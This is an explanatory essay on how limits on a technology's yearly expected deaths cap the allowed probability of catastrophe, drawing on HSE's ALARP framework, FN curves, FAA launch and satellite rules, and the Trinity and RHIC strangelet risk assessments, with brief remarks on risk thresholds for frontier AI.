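# Limits on Expected Deaths from a Single Technology, and the Probability of Catastrophe They Allow

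## What is a limit on expected deaths?

A limit on expected deaths is the maximum number of people an activity may kill per year on average. The average includes accidents that have never happened, with the deaths from each possible accident weighted by its probability. Engineers and regulators calculate expected deaths for chemical plants, dams and nuclear power stations, and the same calculation works for disasters far larger than any of those could cause.

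Suppose a country's quarries kill ten people every year, in ten separate accidents. Suppose also that a laboratory in the same country stores a dangerous virus, and that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that the virus escapes and kills ten million people. The quarries and the laboratory each cause ten expected deaths a year, because a millionth of ten million is ten. Any limit on yearly expected deaths, applied to each, would therefore either permit both or rule out both.

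Many people would object to treating the quarries and the laboratory alike, and they would have reasons. Over a century, the quarries will kill about a thousand people. The laboratory will almost certainly (99.99%) kill nobody in that time, but if it does kill, it will kill ten million. Anyone can check the quarry figure against death records, but the laboratory figure is much harder to check. If the true chance of escape were one in a thousand a year, expected deaths would be 10,000 a year, yet a century without an escape would still be about 90% likely. Ten million deaths at once might also wreck the hospitals and government that the survivors depend on. One reason to prefer the laboratory is that it very probably won't kill anyone this year, whereas the quarries are sure to. *How to measure Risk?*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand from a Norwegian university, lists other things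 that affect people's attitudes to a risk, including dread, familiarity, control and whether those exposed chose it, none of which affects the figure of ten expected deaths a year.

The figure itself has an exact definition. Expected deaths are the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the number it kills:

expected deaths = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

The severity of an outcome, N, is the number of people it would kill, and p is its probability in a stated period, normally one year. The period matters because a chance of one in a million per year is about one in ten thousand per century. The death limit, L, is the largest number of expected deaths that society will accept from one activity in that period. Each catastrophe adds p times N to the activity's expected deaths, so L also limits how probable each catastrophe may be.

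TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in the Dutch university's online engineering textbook, gives the same sum but points out that it does not show whether the deaths come from many small accidents or a few enormous ones. The chapter also gives a broader definition, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. In their definition, a risk is the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and expected deaths are a one-number summary of that list.

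### One person's risk and the whole toll

Individual risk is the yearly probability that the activity kills one particular exposed person. If everyone exposed runs the same individual risk, expected deaths per year are that risk times the number of people. Dividing expected deaths by the number of people therefore gives the individual risk. Haugen and Rausand do this with round, now rather old figures for American roads. With 15 million accidents a year and one death for every 300 accidents, there are 50,000 deaths a year. Dividing by 200 million inhabitants gives each of them a yearly risk of 25 in 100,000.

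An activity that is safe enough for each person may not be safe enough altogether. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a fairly safe car, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year of causing a death through technical failure. That is in the same range as the Dutch death rate from traffic in general, about 4 in 100,000 a year, so a buyer might reasonably accept the risk. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death in a century. If it sells 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and there may well be public anger, even though the risk to each driver is the same.

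A limit on individual risk allows the same risk per car whether there are 1,000 cars or 10 million, but under a limit on the whole technology, each unit has to be safer the more widely people use the technology. If L were ten deaths a year, the maker could put at most a million of these cars on the road. To sell 10 million, it would first have to cut the yearly risk per car to one in a million.

The two limits differ most for catastrophes. If the laboratory's ten million victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's risk is roughly one in 800 million a year. Even if the virus would kill every resident of a single city of ten million, each resident's risk is one in a million a year, which British regulators regard as very low. A rule that limited only individual risk would probably allow the laboratory.

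Conversely, a limit on the total can allow a few people to face a high risk. If an activity kills one person a year, always from the same village of fifty, the total is small, but each villager has a one in fifty chance of dying of it this year. This is why the Delft textbook treats individual risk as a question of fairness and calls for separate limits on individual risk and on the total effect.

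Employers could also exploit a measure that considers only the risk to each individual. If a firm keeps replacing exposed workers, each worker's exposure is short and each one's risk is small, but the number of deaths stays the same. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mentions this tactic in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE's remedy is to assess the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site.

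Collective risk is usually called societal risk. The term can mean either the risk of accidents that kill many people at once or an activity's total death toll across a population. The 10 million cars have a high societal risk only in the sense of total toll, since they kill people one or two at a time. A death limit applies to the total toll, and engineers use a different tool for large accidents.

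### How to read an FN curve

An FN curve is a graph that shows the difference between the quarries and the laboratory. The horizontal axis shows N, a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Because F includes every accident that kills N or more people, the curve can only stay level or fall as N increases. The nuclear industry began using FN curves in the 1960s, and many other industries now use them.

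TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds a risk curve from two possible accidents: one that kills 10 people, with a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and one that kills 100, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. Both kill at least 10 people, so the curve stays at 0.011, the sum of the two probabilities, from N = 1 to N = 10. Only the larger accident kills more than 10, so the curve then drops to 0.001, where it stays until N = 100 before falling to zero.

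The area under this curve is 10 × 0.011 plus 90 × 0.001, which comes to 0.2. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 10 plus 0.001 × 100, also 0.2 a year. The area under an FN curve always equals expected deaths, but it is hard to judge by eye because engineers usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales. Each step on these scales multiplies by ten, so that accidents with one victim and accidents with a million fit on the same page. The stretch from 1 to 10 deaths then looks as wide as the stretch from 100,000 to a million.

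The quarries' curve is ten accidents a year at N = 1 and zero for any larger N. The laboratory's curve is flat at one in a million a year up to N = 10 million. The area under each curve is ten, the expected number of deaths a year.

Regulators can draw a line across the graph, called an FN criterion, and say that an activity's curve should not cross it. A death limit restricts only the area under the curve, whereas an FN criterion restricts the curve's height at every N. The quarries can therefore meet the criterion and the laboratory can fail it, even though their expected deaths are equal. People disagree about how steeply the line should fall, because a steeper line is stricter on large accidents relative to small ones.

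### Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

Deciding whether to tolerate a risk takes more than knowing its size and shape. HSE makes this decision using a framework it first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to workplace hazards in general. HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with risk increasing from bottom to top and two boundaries across it. An activity's position in the triangle depends on the individual risk it poses and the wider concern it causes in society.

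A risk above the upper boundary is intolerable. HSE will in principle rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable, meaning about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life, and inspectors will not usually ask for further reductions. Risks between the two boundaries are tolerable. People live with them for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, on the understanding that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed from time to time. HSE insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". Society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk that some of the people exposed would never have agreed to.

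The legal meaning of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court held that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from averting it only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

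ALARP resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis but reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary analysis, a firm adopts a safety measure only if the benefits exceed the costs, whereas under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly out of proportion to the benefits. A guard rail that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million worth of harm would fail the ordinary test, but the law might still require it. HSE gives no formula for how far the costs may exceed the benefits, but says the excess can be larger where the initial risk is larger. In practice, inspectors seldom do this calculation and usually compare what the firm has done with established good practice. ALARP does not mean zero risk, so accidents will sometimes happen at sites that have done everything the law requires.

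"Gross disproportion" has drawn criticism because it is loosely defined. The court in *Quantum v Baker*, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. A British taskforce on nuclear regulation took up the criticism in 2025 and proposed a plainer test of what is proportionate. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and to have an expert panel clarify what "tolerable" means there, while leaving HSE's general framework unchanged. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

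### Limits, cost-benefit tests and bans

HSE's framework combines hard limits with cost-benefit tests. A hard limit is a ceiling that no benefit can justify exceeding. HSE treats such limits as a matter of equity, since everyone has a claim to some minimum of protection. But it argues that relying on them alone leads regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, at great expense for little safety. A cost-benefit test used alone permits any number of deaths if the gains are large enough, and it can forbid even a very small risk that brings no gain. HSE objects that such a test sets no upper limit on risk, although society regards some risks as unacceptable.

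In the car example, ten million cars cause 100 expected deaths a year, which breaks a hard limit of ten no matter how much the drivers enjoy them. The cars could well pass a cost-benefit test, which compares a money value for those deaths with what the drivers gain. With only 1,000 cars, expected deaths fall to 0.01 a year, far below the limit, so a hard limit requires nothing more of the manufacturer. ALARP would still require the manufacturer to fit a £5 bolt if it would cure the fault.

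Whether operators should have any such duty below the limit is being debated in the United States. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) describes a July proposal by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep its limits on radiation doses but drop the requirement that operators hold doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the US counterpart of ALARP. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Ho Nieh of the NRC defended the plan by comparing it to a road with a 55 mph limit. If a second rule told motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, they wouldn't know whether that meant 50, 45 or 25. He has a point about clarity, though drivers under the limit must still slow down for fog. Under his approach, an operator just below the limit would have no duty to take even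 a cheap and obvious precaution.

HSE calls its limits guidelines for people to apply with common sense, so they are less strict than the phrase "hard limit" suggests. It also accepts that rescuers may briefly run risks in the intolerable zone to save lives.

A limit allows an activity if its risk is low enough, while a ban prohibits it whatever the risk. Under a ban on cars, nobody could sell one even if engineers had cut its risk to one in a billion. A limit that nobody can meet works as a ban. Britain outlawed the manufacture and use of the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 largely because it is a potent carcinogen that passes readily into the air, and regulators did not trust any method of controlling exposure. HSE says that such cases are rare.

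HSE also says that the consequences of some hazards may be too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. A limit on expected deaths, by contrast, allows a disaster of any size if its probability is low enough.

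## How does such a limit cap the probability of catastrophe?

A catastrophe that would kill N people and has a yearly probability of p adds p × N to a technology's expected deaths. If society accepts at most L, then

p × N ≤ L, and therefore p ≤ L/N

The technology may also kill people in other ways. Those deaths can only add to the expected total, since neither a probability nor a death toll can be negative, so p ≤ L/N still holds for each catastrophe. But a technology can meet this bound for every catastrophe and still break the limit, because the expected deaths from all of them together can exceed L.

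The table gives the highest yearly probability that each limit allows for catastrophes of four sizes. The last column covers the death of everyone alive, taken as 8 billion people.

| Death limit (L) | Kills 1,000 | Kills 1 million | Kills 100 million | Kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 80 million |
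| 1,000 | no cap | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 10,000 | no cap | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 million | no cap | no cap | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,000 |

"No cap" means that the catastrophe could happen every year without breaking the limit.

None of these values of L is a recommendation. Most of the examples below use 1,000 because it divides easily. It caps the probability of everyone dying at 1 in 8 million a year. The cap is proportional to L, so anyone who thinks society would accept ten times as many deaths gets a cap ten times as high.

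If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. Even a risk of one in a million a year, which HSE regards as very low, would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year if everyone on Earth faced it.

The inequality also caps how severe a catastrophe can be at a given probability. If engineers can show only that a catastrophe is less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, then at L = 1,000 they shouldn't run anything that could kill more than ten million people.

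### Ordinary accidents and several disasters at once

Most technologies kill some people in ordinary accidents, and these deaths count toward the limit. If B is the number of ordinary deaths a year, L − B expected deaths remain for catastrophe, so p ≤ (L − B)/N. If L is 1,000 and B is 900, 100 remain, and the cap on the probability of killing everyone falls from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 80 million. A technology with B above L breaks the limit even if it could never cause a catastrophe.

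Oddly, a firm can offset a higher probability of catastrophe by preventing ordinary deaths. If it prevented 100 of those 900 deaths, it could let the yearly probability of killing everyone rise by 1 in 80 million without changing its expected deaths. A regulator could hardly check that the probability had risen by no more than that.

The same subtraction works for several catastrophes. Suppose, again with L = 1,000, that a technology has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 10 million. Each adds 100 expected deaths a year, which leaves 800 for a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The yearly probability of that catastrophe can then be at most 800 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 10 million, which is only slightly lower than the 1 in 8 million allowed without the two smaller accidents. If the first accident had a yearly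 chance of 10% instead of 1%, it would use up the whole limit by itself.

### A whole range of severities

Real disasters come in many sizes, and an FN curve covers the whole range. The area under the curve is the sum of its heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This sum equals expected deaths because it counts each accident once per death. An accident that kills three people, for example, is counted at N = 1, 2 and 3.

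A common assumption is that the curve is a power law, F = C/N^a. C is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a sets how quickly larger accidents become rarer. Accidents that kill at least ten times as many people are ten times rarer if a is 1, and a hundred times rarer if a is 2.

The curve has to stop at the world's population. A comment in *My (rough) numbers suggest a 6% chance that 100% of people die*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that under a plain power law, a step from 8 billion deaths to 16 billion is as likely as a step from 4 billion to 8 billion. The sums below therefore stop at 8 billion, and the height of the curve there is the yearly probability that everyone dies.

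For a = 2, the sum is C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which levels off at about 1.6C. For a = 1, it is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which keeps growing slowly and reaches about 23C. For a = 0.5, it is roughly 2C times the square root of 8 billion, or about 180,000C. The next table shows what each curve allows at L = 1,000.

| a | Expected deaths a year | Highest C allowed | Resulting yearly probability that everyone dies |
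|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6C | about 610 fatal accidents a year | about 1 in 100 million billion |
| 1 | 23C | about 43 fatal accidents a year | about 1 in 190 million |
| 0.5 | 180,000C | one fatal accident every 180 years | 1 in 16 million |

When a is 2, accidents that kill 1,000 people or more contribute only about 0.1% of expected deaths. When a is 1, each tenfold range contributes about the same amount, so accidents that kill 10 to 100 people contribute about as much as those that kill 100 million to a billion. The largest accidents contribute most of the expected deaths when a is below 1. At 0.5, accidents that kill at least 80 million people, 1% of humanity, contribute about 95% of expected deaths, including the half that comes from accidents that kill everyone. This is why the last cap is exactly half of the 1 in 8 million that applies when the only possible accident is one that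 kills everyone.

That half depends on cutting the curve off abruptly at 8 billion. If the curve bends downwards before that point, as the forum commenter thinks it must, the death of everyone contributes less.

The value of a has to be estimated from data, and it differs between kinds of disaster. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds a value near 1 for events that cut the population by at least 1%. It also warns that the historical record is very likely biased, because the rate of catastrophes seems to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s.

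### A forum calculation about extinction

Commenters on the same forum have made this kind of calculation for AI. In *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, one writer was willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT language model from OpenAI. Someone replied that this came to 800,000 expected deaths. Another commenter argued that the true figure would be far higher, because a technology that might kill everyone might also kill only some people.

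This commenter assumed that deaths follow a Pareto distribution, which is a power law with a minimum, and set the exponent a at 1.60 and the probability of 8 billion deaths at 1 in 10,000. These values give a minimum of 25.3 million deaths and an average of about 67 million, more than the number of people who die of all causes in a year.

The arithmetic is right, but a minimum of 25 million deaths means that every new GPT would be certain to kill at least that many people. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without any such catastrophe. The problem comes from combining a steep curve with a fairly high probability of 8 billion deaths. As the death toll decreases from 8 billion, the probability rises so fast that it reaches 100% at 25 million. A curve like this can describe wars because it assumes that a war has already broken out, but most releases of a language model presumably don't start a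 catastrophe of any size.

It also looks as if 1.60 is the wrong number. It comes from data on battle deaths per war. According to *How bad could a war get*, another discussion on the forum, six papers and a book fitted power laws to such data and found exponents from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. But statisticians use two different exponents for a power law. One is for the probability of at least N deaths, as in an FN curve, and the other, which is always higher by one, is for the probability of exactly N deaths. The same discussion calls 1.60 low because most power laws have values between 2 and 3, which is a standard remark about the second kind of exponent. If 1.60 is of that kind, as seems very likely, then a for wars is only 0.60, and the largest wars contribute most of the expected deaths.

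With a at 0.60, the commenter's method gives a minimum of about 1,700 deaths and, with the curve cut off at 8 billion, an average of about 2 million. The method still treats at least that minimum as certain, which is still hard to believe, but where the curve starts now has little effect on the average. When a is well below 1, the average is close to 800,000 divided by (1 − a). So the commenter was right that 800,000 is too low, but probably by a factor of two or three, not 84. At L = 1,000 the correction makes no difference, since 800,000 is already 800 times the limit.

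### Per year, per project and per century

The forum writer's limit applies to each release, whereas L applies to each year. Multiplying the per-release limit by the number of releases in a year converts one to the other, so five releases at 1 in 10,000 each give a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. The writer noted that AI might reduce other dangers, but that if this took several more GPTs, their combined risk would start to cancel the gain.

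If a catastrophe has probability p each year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. When p is small, this is nearly p × T, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1% a century. For larger risks, the approximation is too high. A yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance over a century, not the 100% that p × T gives.

A yearly limit of L = 1,000 allows 100,000 expected deaths over a century, and a chance of about 1 in 80,000 that everyone dies. A cumulative limit covers the whole life of a technology. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in total, and people used the technology for a century, the yearly allowance would be ten expected deaths and the cap on the probability of killing everyone would be 1 in 800 million a year.

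The choice of period also leaves room for manipulation. An experiment with a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone causes 10,000 expected deaths, which is ten times the limit if it takes place within one year. If the laboratory spreads the same experiment evenly over ten years, it causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and passes, even though the total chance of disaster is the same. A cumulative limit would prevent this because it would apply to all 10,000 expected deaths together.

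Regulators set limits in units that suit the industry. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that aviation uses flight-hours and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years. Limits in these units don't cap total expected deaths, which grow with every extra hour flown or reactor built. They also argue that a limit for a shorter period should be lower, because the period contains less of the overall risk. Shorter periods are easier to assess but can miss slow harms. For AI, they suggest that twelve months would fit the business calendar, but that someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years.

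### Dividing the limit among operators and hazards

If m operators share a limit L equally, each may cause L/m expected deaths, so its probability of catastrophe can be at most L/(m × N). Ten laboratories sharing a limit of 1,000 would each have to keep the chance of killing everyone below 1 in 80 million a year. If each treated the whole limit as its own, together they could cause 10,000 expected deaths. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to L. When an eleventh laboratory opens, the other ten have to become safer unless the regulator has kept part of the limit in reserve, and getting them to do so is hard when they are rivals, as AI companies are.

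Many real limits apply to each site, regardless of how many sites there are. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. One site at that limit would have such an accident every 5,000 years on average, but 500 such sites would have one every ten years between them, even though each site met the criterion.

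A Dutch proposal described by TU Delft does account for the number of sites. It starts from a national limit and derives an FN criterion of C/N² for each site, where C is inversely proportional to the number of independent sites. With the values that reproduce the Dutch rule for chemical plants, C is 1 in 1,000 for each site if there are 1,000 sites, and half that if there are 2,000.

A limit can also be split among the hazards of a single machine. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim in aviation is less than one accident caused by system failure per ten million flight hours. Engineers assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they allow each one accident per billion hours. But if there are really 200 such conditions, and each just meets its target, the aircraft has twice the accident rate that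 the designers aimed for.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the US, has merged such shares into one limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed a launch only if expected public casualties, including injuries as well as deaths, were no more than 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. The US Air Force had already made the same change after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit.

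The old limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards added up to 90 in a million, so the total barely changed, as Koessler and colleagues point out. But operators can now offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. A rocket with a debris risk of 60 in a million and no other risks would have failed the old rule but passes the new one.

The FAA also loosened the limit by stating it to one significant figure. An estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000, so it passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this put the effective limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate casualties that precisely. For instance, the Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, and valid methods gave it failure probabilities ranging from under 2% to over 4%. This is a fair point about precision,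 but it doesn't explain why the operator should get the benefit of the doubt. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have ruled out any launch with an estimate above 95 in a million. The FAA rejected this as implying too many significant figures, although 9 in 100,000 also has only one.

The 2016 rule also gave launch and re-entry separate allowances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, as they stood in August 2026, still allow 1 in 10,000 expected casualties for each launch and another 1 in 10,000 for each re-entry, so a mission that does both can use 2 in 10,000. ACTA found that neither allowance covers the risk from a vehicle that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth by itself. The FAA agreed, and said the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries.

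### What counts as one technology?

L limits one technology, so the total risk that society permits depends on how many technologies it counts. If it counted fifty, and each reached its limit of 1,000 expected deaths solely through the chance of killing everyone, the combined chance would be 1 in 160,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,600 a century.

Satellites show how much the choice of unit matters. Under American guidelines, an operator that disposes of a satellite by letting it fall back into the atmosphere should keep the chance of a casualty below 1 in 10,000. Ailor (2020) explains that this figure refers to the same object re-entering 10,000 times. That many re-entries were a remote prospect when satellites were few, but companies now plan constellations of thousands and replace the satellites regularly.

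The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimated that by 2035 falling debris might kill or injure 0.6 people a year. Six thousand satellites reentering each year, each at the 1 in 10,000 limit, would give the same figure. The report noted that regulators assess each spacecraft individually and so leave out the cumulative risk.

Starlink satellites account for over 85% of the expected risk, and the estimate assumes that pieces of them reach the ground. SpaceX has told regulators that none do, and *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people* describes the company's request for a correction. The FAA accepted that the added risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right. But a limit for each satellite would allow 0.6 casualties a year whether or not pieces reach the ground, and 1.2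 with twice as many satellites.

HSE applies its limit of 1 in 5,000 to a "single major industrial activity", which it defines as one whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical plant and storage that one company controls in one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The definition is sensible enough for planning decisions about a particular neighbourhood. But if a company moved half its tanks to another town, it would have two activities, and the limit would allow each of them a major accident once in 5,000 years.

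Relabelling a technology costs almost nothing, unlike moving tanks. A laboratory that works on ten dangerous viruses could describe its work as ten technologies and claim an allowance of 1,000 expected deaths for each. A software company could call every new version a separate product. An operator can also choose a convenient baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, the limit should usually apply to the increase. But they warn that it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it does, each company can say that it adds very little to the risk the others have created.

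Technology labels can be too broad as well as too narrow. If all of biotechnology counted as one technology, a single careless laboratory could use up the allowance of expected deaths that it shares with every vaccine factory in the world.

A better rule might group activities by the catastrophe they could cause. For example, everything that could release an engineered virus would share one limit, whoever did the work and whatever they called it. A laboratory that split in two would have to split its share, so it would gain nothing. A regulator would still have to decide which catastrophes count as the same, and would need authority over everyone who could cause them. The FAA lacks that authority even for satellites, because it cannot regulate those that foreign companies launch from outside the United States.

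## How was the argument made about particle colliders?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb seem to have been the first people to ask how small a chance of killing everyone is small enough. In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues worked through the physics and found no reason to expect such a reaction to spread. They allowed a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but they did not estimate that probability.

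In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, gave a number for the risk of igniting the air and sea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. He told Buck that it came out slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives the figure as one in three million, or about 800 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which, taken literally, rules out accepting any chance at all.

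Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought the figure was meaningless. After H. C. Dudley revived it in a 1975 article, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

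Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's probability. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that he did regard about three in a million as the limit of acceptable risk. The magazine's readers don't seem to have objected to either the probability or the limit.

### The killer strangelet

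In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, the strangelet, and compared it to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, notes that his attempt to calm fears about black holes seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

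A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Nobody knows whether a stable one can exist. If it can, theory suggests it would almost certainly have a positive charge, so electrons would gather around it as they do around any nucleus, and it would be harmless.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), written at the European physics laboratory CERN, describes how a negatively charged strangelet might destroy the Earth. It would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Once it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually convert the planet into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres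 in radius, perhaps with an explosion like a supernova.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a strangelet disaster:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm.
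- A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to make such a lump.
- The lump must settle into a negative charge.

They considered each of these unlikely. They also thought RHIC was less likely to produce strangelets than the less powerful machines that had already run safely. They believed theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster, but they also wanted evidence that did not depend only on theory, and the Moon provided it.

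### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays, including fast heavy nuclei, have been striking the iron in its surface for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

Let q be the probability that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Busza and colleagues calculated, in a revised version of their paper, that collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies would have left about 2 × 10¹⁶ × q dangerous strangelets on the Moon. Because the Moon still exists, they took this number to be less than one, which puts q below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Multiplying this by the limit on q gives a chance of catastrophe of at most 1 in 100,000 over that period.

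The bound changes under other assumptions. If slower iron collisions are just as likely to make strangelets, it falls to 2 in 100 billion, because slower cosmic rays are far more common than fast ones. If only nuclei as heavy as gold striking iron count, but the lower energy is enough, the bound is 2 in a million. If both gold and full RHIC energy are required, the Moon gives no useful bound. Busza and colleagues favoured 2 in 100 billion because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable stand-in for gold.

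Particles made in the two kinds of collision would also move at different speeds. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could come out almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it makes flies onward at high speed and would probably break up before it stopped. If collisions make only strangelets that move slowly relative to the colliding pair of nuclei, the Moon's survival is no evidence that RHIC is safe.

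Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on, as in RHIC, and any slow strangelets they produced would end up in the gas that forms stars. By their estimate, an average star would contain 10¹⁶ × q strangelets, and each contaminated star would eventually explode like a supernova. Over ten billion years, a galaxy with 25 billion stars would then average 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × q extra explosions a year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues argued that they would have noticed if strangelets had increased that rate by more than half. This puts q below 10⁻¹⁹, and the chance of catastrophe over ten years below 2 in 100 million. For a slow catastrophe, in which the Earth might last up to a billion years, their bound was 2 in a million.

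The supernova argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing on Earth but decay in space well before a star formed around it. Busza and colleagues conceded in their revision that under worst-case assumptions of this kind, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory bound. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* describes more loopholes.

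### What the physicists first said about the bounds

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But over 500 million years, a bound of 2 in a billion a year allows an average of one dangerous strangelet and a 63% chance of at least one. As Kent pointed out, their result shows only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in that period.

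In the first version of the Brookhaven report, the bounds from the Moon were ten times weaker than in the revision, including bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. Busza and colleagues wrote that these left "a comfortable margin of error". They also described Dar's limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. By that standard, a risk that made the end of the world likely within five years would count as safe.

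These remarks surprised Kent so much that he suspected a confusion. In a note added in 2015, he guessed that it came from treating strong evidence against a near-certain catastrophe as overwhelming evidence of safety. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the chance that the Moon survived them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the Moon would have received only one dangerous strangelet on average and would have had a 37% chance of escaping, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

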